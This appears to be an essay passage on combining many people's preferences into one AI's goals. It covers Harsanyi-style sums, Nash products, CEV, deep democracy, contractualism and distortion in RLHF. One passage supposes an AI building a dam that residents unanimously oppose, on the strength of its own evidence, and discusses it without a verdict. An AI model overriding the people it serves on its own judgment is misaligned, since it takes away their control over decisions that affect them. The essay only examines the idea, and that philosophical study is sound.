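The proof treats the starting weights as probabilities in an imaginary world, where a coin decides whether things work as Alice believes, with her utilities at stake, or as Bob believes, with his. The best policy for that world is Pareto-optimal in the real one. A red cake there would be evidence that the coin had chosen Alice, so the weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. But the robot hasn't learned anything about whose preferences matter more, because the change in weights only settles a bet between Alice and Bob about the facts.

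If the principals have the same beliefs, they always give the same probability to what the agent sees, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not determine the starting weights. Any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet on the cake.

### Losing influence for good

Once everyone has seen that the cake is red, Alice and Bob agree about its colour, but Bob's weight stays at 0.1. If the robot later has to divide a second cake whose colour nobody disputes, it gives that one to Alice too. Bob can regain influence only if the robot observes something else that he predicted better than she did.

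The shift can be drastic even when the disagreement is small. In the example of the AI's time, if the weights start equal and the AI then observes something Bob considered twice as likely as Ann did, Ann's share falls from three quarters to nothing. Small differences also add up. Suppose Alice gives each day a 60% chance of rain and Bob gives it 40%, and neither changes their mind as the days pass. If it rains on 60 of the next 100 days, Alice's weight grows about 3,300-fold relative to Bob's. Bob would lose much less if he had given even a 1% chance to Alice's view of the weather, because these observations could then never push his weight below about 1%.

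*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017), a longer version of the work, gives a practical reason to accept such shifts. Two nations might share one powerful AI, or each might hurry to build its own and take less care over safety. They are more likely to share if the terms look attractive to both, and a policy that settles their bets looks better to each than one that doesn't, partly because each expects the other to lose. The loser may then want to leave the agreement, as Hobbes's Foole would, and Bob is in this position as soon as he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell note that their approach helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

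Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities can't keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Critch and Russell's theorem therefore applies to people who start from different probabilities and still disagree after learning from each other.

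This seems acceptable as a contract between two well-informed adults, but it is much harder to defend as a rule of fairness. Bob is just as hungry whether or not he is right about the colour, and people often have false beliefs because of bad schooling or propaganda. The bet also lowers their total expected utility, whatever the odds. If the chance of a red cake is really *p*, Alice can expect 30*p* and Bob 30(1 − *p*), which add up to 30, while an even split gives them 40 between them.

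### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that when people agree on a choice for opposite reasons, their agreement gives society no reason to make that choice. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a free bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

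Mongin holds that a preference alone does not give an outside observer a reason to act. The observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, which here are their probabilities and utilities, and in this case those reasons conflict. Mongin calls agreement that rests on conflicting reasons spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a political example. Both sides in a dispute over an amendment may support a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each believes that more than two thirds of the voters are on its side.

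Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he dies. A man who is 85% sure of winning has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so he prefers to fight. If both are that sure, they agree to the duel, although their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. Their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

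Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto principle to options whose odds everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's probabilities must be a weighted average of individual probabilities. If society gives Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight, it puts the chance of a red cake at 50%. It then expects the bet to give each of them 15, so it prefers to cut the cake in half.

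In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a less drastic restriction, which counts an agreement only if some single belief would justify it to everyone. They reason that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but that when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody is probably mistaken. The duel fails this test, because each man would need at least a five-in-six chance of winning. The cake bet fails it too. The bridge might pass if those who dislike the old way of life would also enjoy the extra convenience, since everyone could then favour the bridge on the belief that little else would change. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

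All these proposals need more information than Harsanyi's theorem did. An observer has to know why people prefer what they do, and choices may not reveal this. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which combines a restricted Pareto principle with range normalisation, explicitly requires the probabilities and utilities that fit a person's choices to be that person's actual reasons for them.

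### When people agree and are still wrong

Even agreement about the odds can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person separately how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew white answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their answers would still give 10%.

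In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss this problem under the name "complementary ignorance". They conclude that society should settle its beliefs and its values separately, because beliefs are a question of evidence and values are a question of ethics. Their theorem relies on events to which everyone assigns nearly the same probability. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will still all give about a 10% chance to its sixth decimal place being a 7. If society respects unanimous preferences only about gambles on such events, its utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it can still form its beliefs in whatever way suits the evidence. This is probably the best way to preserve Harsanyi's conclusion, though it doesn't settle whose beliefs to trust.

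### When people are unsure of the odds

People often don't have exact probabilities. Ann might consider any chance of rain from 50% to 70% plausible, and prefer one plan to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in that range. If Bob's range is 60% to 90%, society can obey the full Pareto principle and give weight to both people's preferences, as long as it uses only probabilities from 60% to 70%. An earlier theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues implies that if the ranges don't overlap, a society that obeys the principle has to ignore someone's preferences.

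*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) shows that an overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In its model, each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for less plausible ones. Nakamura proved that society's penalty for any probability must be at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. Society's penalty must also be zero for some probability, so everyone with a positive weight must consider that probability among the most plausible. If Ann's best guess is 60% and Bob's is 61%, society has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. The result assumes that each person has two outcomes that only they care about.

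Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, allow people to be undecided between options and study the principle that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians consider a reform, and both put the chance of one state of the world between 20% and 80%. The reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70 in that state, and gives the first −70 and the second 30 in the other. Keeping the status quo gives both 0. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if the chance is 80%, and the second expects 10 if it is 20%, so neither judges the status quo at least as good. But the reform's utilities add up to −40 in both states, so a society that adds them up must prefer the status quo, which violates the principle.

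The politicians' unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are identical, because each has a different part of the same probability range in mind. Kurata and Nakamura proved that society can satisfy the principle only by counting a single person's tastes, unless everyone it counts has the same precise probability rather than a range.

The principle works better when it covers only options on which people's tastes don't conflict. Suppose both politicians would get 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so the reform is worthwhile only if the chance of the first state is at least 70%. One thinks this chance is between 60% and 80%, and the other thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither endorses the reform. A society that considered 80% the only plausible chance would endorse it, and the restricted principle forbids this. In general, if we pick one plausible probability from each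 person, society must also consider some weighted average of them plausible, so it can't discard the doubts that keep people from endorsing a policy.

The drawback is that society may be undecided as well. If both politicians have the same range, from 20% to 80%, society has to keep the whole range and can't settle on one number. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* for people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. In their setting, the principle needs no such restriction, and society must keep a weighted sum for every combination of utility functions that people consider plausible for themselves.

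### Actual and informed preferences

Whoever programs the robot still has to decide whether it should carry out Alice and Bob's bet. Both of them want it, and each knows what the other believes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. A government can take this position by letting people gamble without approving of it, but the robot can't, because it has to choose how to divide the cake.

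The alternative is to give people what they would want if they were better informed, as in proposals to extrapolate human preferences. But the result depends on what they learn. If Alice and Bob both learned that the cake was red, Alice would still want the bet and Bob would refuse it. If they learned only that red and green were equally likely, both would prefer to share. Even a robot that doesn't know the colour can reject the bet, because no single probability makes it better than sharing for both of them.

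Other cases depend on who is right. Suppose everyone in a valley opposes a dam because they think it will probably burst, while an AI has good evidence that it is safe. The residents share the same tastes and beliefs, so their unanimity isn't spurious, and a society that averaged their beliefs would not build the dam. An AI that served their informed preferences would build it. It could show them the evidence first, which would often end the disagreement. If it didn't, the AI would have to choose between what they want and what it thinks they would want if they were better informed. Under the theory of rational choice, each person should act on their own beliefs, but the theory doesn't settle whose beliefs someone else should use when acting for them.

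## Choosing the goals of one AI

Besides deciding whose beliefs to use, someone who builds an AI to act for many people has to supply the inputs that the formal results require. Harsanyi's theorem needs a fixed list of people and their utility functions, and Nash's rule also needs a disagreement point. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, discuss developers who hope to avoid disputes in moral philosophy by having machines follow what people collectively want. They argue that these developers still have to make disputed moral decisions about who has a say, how to measure what people want and which rule combines the results. These decisions become harder to see once they are built into a trained model.

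### Who counts

Suppose that Bob would use his share of the AI's time to look after a dog, and that the dog benefits exactly as much as he does, so its utility is also √(1 − *x*). Ann would use her share to write a novel for a reader who hasn't been born yet, and the reader's utility is *x*, like hers. If the AI stands idle, everyone gets 0. For more than two parties, Nash's rule multiplies all their gains. Ann's share of the time then depends on whom we count:

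| Who counts | Ann's share under the sum | Ann's share under the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ann, Bob and the dog | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ann, Bob and the future reader | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If the dog is counted, Ann loses her whole share of the time under the sum rule and a quarter of it under the product rule, although neither her preferences nor Bob's have changed. Under the product rule, she gets 2/(*n* + 2) of the time if *n* individuals, including Bob, share his interest, so her share approaches zero as *n* grows.

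This matters a great deal for minds that can copy themselves. If Bob were an AI, he could make 97 copies and reduce Ann's share to 2%. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib want markets and democracy to govern even the far future, but they warn that AI voters who reproduce easily could break the system. Counting the copies as one party would restore Ann's share to two thirds, but then we would have to say how much two minds must differ before they count separately. We also don't merge human voters just because they want the same thing.

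A designer might leave the dog out of the AI's goals and rely on Bob to care about it. This protects only animals that someone like Bob cares about. On the other hand, if Bob's utility already rises when the dog does well, counting the dog separately counts its welfare twice.

### Which preferences

Whether this is double counting depends on what we mean by Bob's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person's preferences about their own welfare from their judgements about what would be best overall. Both can differ from what people tell a developer. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is good evidence about what they would enjoy, but poor evidence about whether the AI should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.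 Similarly, if most raters don't notice that a certain kind of joke is demeaning, giving every rater equal weight will produce an AI that tells such jokes. It may be better to ask the people the jokes are about.

Some people also want others to suffer, and Harsanyi's theorem gives their preferences positive weight like any others. Harsanyi later argued for leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Most people would probably agree, but the theorem's premises don't justify it. An AI that ignores spite will sometimes reject an option that everyone, including the spiteful, prefers, so it violates the Pareto principle as the theorem states it. The theorem can still apply to the preferences left after somebody removes the bad ones, but that person needs a moral theory to decide which ones to remove.

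### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these idealised wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Spite and ignorance would stop influencing the AI's goals to the extent that people would outgrow them under these conditions.

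The proposal works best if people's wishes become more alike as they reflect. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that they will. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end when technology lets people pursue what they ultimately care about. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so even those whose views are similar now could end up far apart after much more of it.

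Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer can have them. If there is no objective moral truth, people also have to choose how to reflect. Some will trust their first intuitions and others will trust simple theories, and it is hard to see why they would all reach the same conclusions.

If idealised wishes still conflict, the designer needs a rule for combining them. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the rule has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities. An AI with any other goal could make a choice that is worse for everyone. Mennen directs this argument at people who want the AI to value equality for its own sake, and asks whether equality is worth that risk.

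Mennen concedes that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation. The argument also assumes a fixed population. If the AI serves everyone alive when it starts, people who want more influence can have many children and teach them their values, or kill people who disagree. Mennen considered fixing an earlier date, such as the day this problem came up in an online discussion. That would stop people from manipulating who is included, but anyone born later would count only as far as the people included care about them.

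Readers also objected that a weighted sum ignores fairness, as in Diamond's example of the kidney. Mennen's reply uses three outcomes:

| Outcome | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, and the two cases are equally likely. An AI that always protects the worse-off person will pick B in both cases, so each person expects a utility of 1. An AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities will pick A in the first case and C in the second, so each expects 2. Before they know which case will arise, both people prefer the second AI.

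This is a good argument against protecting the worse-off person one decision at a time. But an AI could instead choose a whole plan in advance, picking the one that makes the lower of the two expected utilities as high as possible. It would then choose A in the first case and C in the second, just like the AI that maximizes the sum. The example therefore gives no reason to stop caring about how equal people's prospects are.

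Another dispute was about people who would do worse with the AI than without it. One reader proposed that the AI should leave nobody worse off in expectation. Another replied that a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave would be worse off if the AI freed the slave, and that this is no reason to leave the slave in captivity. The first reader answered that CEV is more about cooperation than altruism. People who expect to lose have a reason to stop the project, and some may have the power to. Uncertainty about who will lose doesn't help much, because people could study the design until they find out. Someone who only wanted to be altruistic could have the AI extrapolate their own altruistic values, without consulting everyone else's.

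### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John (2025) proposes that advanced AI should follow deep democracy, a process that responds to all of every person's values, including how strongly they hold them. Most people have no chance of building an AI that serves their values alone. Building one would be coercive, and if many people tried, they would race each other and destroy a lot of value. Under deep democracy, a 51% majority couldn't simply get its way, and even very unusual values would have some influence on the future. It would also hedge against a mistaken moral theory taking control of everything.

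Supporters illustrate this with a disagreement about nature. Suppose that 49% of people want to spread nature to other planets, 1% want to prevent the suffering of wild animals, and the rest don't mind either way. A compromise could spread only forms of life that can't suffer, or spread ordinary animals and look after their welfare. This works because the two groups care about different features of the same ecosystems. If the 49% wanted the animals to suffer, no compromise would benefit both groups.

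One suggestion for implementing deep democracy is that everyone rates each outcome from 1 to 10 and the AI picks the outcome whose ratings have the highest product. This resembles Nash's rule but doesn't measure gains from a disagreement point. Suppose two people rate one outcome 9 and 2, and another 4 and 4. The products are 18 and 16, so the first outcome wins. If the scale runs from 0 to 9 instead, every rating drops by 1, the products are 8 and 9, and the second outcome wins.

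Critics object that "responding to every person's values" sounds good almost by definition, and that the difficulties appear only when someone specifies the procedure. They also question who would adopt the proposal. For almost anyone, the best AI is one that pursues what they themselves care about, which may include other people's welfare. AI companies mostly sell a service that follows customers' instructions, and customers may not want an AI that keeps interrupting its work to pursue a compromise among all of humanity. Supporters accept that the proposal isn't neutral, since somebody has to decide whose values are included. They hope that most people would still prefer it to a dictatorship or a destructive race. This is plausible, but someone with a good chance of becoming the dictator might prefer to take the risk.

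### Trade between value systems

One critic pointed out that trade already gives people a fine-grained way to satisfy many different preferences, and that redistributing wealth might achieve more than a new voting system. Forethought analyses when people with different moral views could reach a very good future by trading. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians wants to create as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. People with different views can sometimes also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could together create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

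Trade achieves much less if both sides always want more and each wants something very specific. Two groups that each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, although their values look similar. Either group might gain more from a deal with environmentalists.

Threats could spoil even a promising bargain. If Bob cares about animals and Ann doesn't, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not he gives in, the world may then be worse by his standards than if Ann had never existed. If a unit of resources can create either 1 unit of good or 100 units of harm, then spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats does more harm than the other 99% can do good. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats deserves considerable effort, but doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented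 them.

The result also depends on who has power when the trading starts. If a few people control everything, everyone else's values may be left out of the bargain. Timing matters too. At present, many people would be content with a deal that gave them goods they could soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about things they can never have enough of, which are harder to trade. Trade can therefore make everyone who takes part better off, given their existing values and holdings, but this doesn't show that those initial holdings were right.

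### Approximating an agreement

An AI can't gather everyone affected by each of its decisions to negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it instead approximate the agreement those people would reach, using only as much effort as the decision warrants. The paper describes this ideal as contractualist, but it is close to Gauthier's view, in that self-interested people join the agreement because it is better for each of them than the best alternative.

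The methods of approximation differ in how the bargaining happens and in what it settles. Real people can negotiate, or the AI can simulate a negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one. The negotiation can settle a single case, the weights that everyone's welfare should get in many cases, or a general rule. Bringing everyone together to discuss one case is the most accurate method but takes the most effort, while following an existing rule takes the least. One intermediate method is for the AI to consider what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way and whether people would accept that.

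Levine and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by taking the expected product of people's gains under each one and subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. Suppose the AI can divide its time between Ann and Bob by following a rule of splitting it evenly, which has no penalty, or by simulating their negotiation, which has a penalty of 0.05. The even split has a product of 0.354. The simulation finds Nash's division, which has a product of 0.385. That improvement of 0.031 is smaller than the penalty, so the AI should follow the rule.

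But if we double Bob's utilities, the improvement doubles to 0.063, and the AI should now simulate the negotiation. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility, but this formula does, because it subtracts a penalty for computing time from the product. We could avoid the problem by comparing the products as percentages, since the even split's product is 92% of the highest on any scale. We would then have to decide how much computing time the other 8% is worth.

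The basic idea seems sensible whichever formula is used. People also rely on rules for routine decisions and save negotiation for unusual or important ones. But an approximation is only as good as what it approximates, which here depends on who the parties are and what they would have without a deal.

### Do people prefer sums or products?

If theory doesn't settle whether to add utilities or multiply them, perhaps we can ask people which compromises they find best. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, did this with adults in the United States. Participants had to choose between three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals would lower the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

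| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum is highest for proposal 2 and the product for proposal 3. Other versions were about waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants also saw charts, which displayed the sums as areas, the products as volumes, or both. Each version of the display had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers in cases where the two rules disagreed and 132 in cases where they agreed:

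| | No charts | Both charts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the proposal with the highest product | 54% | 73% |
| Rules disagree: chose the proposal with the highest sum | 17% | 11% |
| Rules agree: chose the proposal that both recommend | 42% | 76% |

Participants favoured the product under every display, even the one showing only the chart designed for sums. They also preferred it to maximin and to sums with a penalty for inequality, except where the penalty made the two rules recommend the same proposals. Without charts, however, many people seem to have struggled with the numbers. Even when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% chose it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

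I don't think these results count against utilitarianism. The numbers in the scenarios are dollars, minutes and years, and most utilitarians think each extra dollar does less good than the last. As Moore and colleagues mention, maximizing the product of several numbers also maximizes the sum of their logarithms. A utilitarian who believed well-being grows with the logarithm of the benefit would therefore make the same choices as someone who multiplied the benefits. The phrase "best compromise" may also have led people to look for a result that every group could accept, which might not be what they consider best overall.

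The product also depends on the starting point. Suppose an earlier scheme had already saved each group $100 per visit, and we add this to every number in the example. The product is then about 4.1 million for proposal 2 and 3.4 million for proposal 3, so the rule switches to proposal 2. The researchers had chosen the starting point for the participants.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models that are now several generations old. The answers of the best model, GPT-4, favoured the product even more strongly than people's did. But when the rules agreed, GPT-4 did better than chance in only one of the four versions of the main test, so it probably wasn't applying either rule. An AI could therefore match people's answers in one kind of case without sharing their idea of a good compromise.

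The choice of rule also matters more in some settings than others. The two rules disagreed in 17% of scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, but in only 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom self-driving cars should spare.

Common intuitions about compromise are worth studying for a practical reason: people may accept an AI's compromises more easily if they match those intuitions. But a match doesn't show that the compromises are fair to people who disagree. If we choose to maximize the product of people's utilities because most people prefer that rule, we have already assumed that the majority should decide how to compromise.

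### What training on human ratings adds up

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models, usually without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Although the comparisons come from many people, the developer fits the reward model as if they all came from one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user" and studies how well the resulting AI serves the real users.

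They assume that people usually choose the answer they prefer, and do so more often the more they prefer it. If the utilities of two answers differ by *d*, a person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where β measures how strongly choices respond to utility.

Suppose β is 5 and there are only two possible answers. For 19% of users, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0. For the other 81%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. A's average utility is 0.19, more than twice B's 0.081. Users in the minority pick A 99% of the time, and those in the majority pick B 62% of the time. B therefore wins about 50.5% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. The minority cares ten times as much, but their comparisons can't fully reflect this because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

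The reward model generally ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points based on their positions in people's rankings. RLHF therefore maximizes neither the sum of utilities nor their product. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda-like rules favour options that few people strongly dislike. This may be one reason chatbots often give safe, average answers, and why values that matter a lot to a small group can disappear.

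Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any AI could achieve divided by the average utility the trained AI achieves. In the example, it is about 2.3. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, even with unlimited data. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses Nash's idea of an equilibrium, not his bargaining rule, to find a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture. In the example, it would also pick B.

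In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and the worst case for RLHF then grows exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model scores that answer accurately but may score the others wrongly, and the trained model has to choose among the others.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and conclude that RLHF is a decent way to increase average utility after all. The exponential result is a worst case, so it doesn't show how badly current chatbots serve their users.

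A good average can also hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether training can achieve the best guarantee for many overlapping groups at once, but someone has to list the groups first. Raters may also lie to gain influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes rules that give them no reason to lie, using the random dictatorship as its main example.

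Measuring distortion requires a scale for comparing users' utilities. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume the same β for everybody. If one person picks the same answer every time and another often hesitates, the model implies that the first cares more. But the first person may only have paid closer attention. The assumption makes it possible to prove theorems about average utility, but it doesn't show that choices reveal how one person's utility compares with another's.

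### Norms and written goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all these methods aim at the wrong target. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. The developer sets these standards, and what the raters personally want matters much less. On this view, training already aligns AI with norms for a particular role, and preferences are only evidence about how to apply them. A self-driving car would follow different norms from an assistant. A good assistant would admit that it isn't sure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to help the user hurt others.

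Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate these norms. They consider a single AI that maximizes humanity's combined preferences neither feasible nor desirable, because it would have to plan for the whole economy, no developer has an incentive to build it impartially, and whoever controlled it would have immense power. Agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. Where AIs hardly affect outsiders, people needn't agree, because each person can use their own AI.

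This avoids much of the mathematics, but people who negotiate over norms still have bargaining power, and someone must still decide who takes part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what makes an agreement fair, though they lean towards Scanlon's idea that nobody should be able to reasonably reject it. That is a moral standard, and they don't claim to derive it from rational choice.

In practice, developers write the norms themselves. In a method called Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from the revised versions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave. The models should follow instructions from users and from businesses that build products on them, but only within limits that OpenAI sets.

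The document contains no utility functions or weights. Outsiders can read it and object to it, which is much harder with a reward model, but OpenAI decides what to change. The document works best when each user's request can be handled separately. If Ann and Bob both want all of an AI's time, a rule to follow each user's instructions doesn't determine how to divide it. AI companies mostly leave this to prices, so Ann gets more time if she can pay more.
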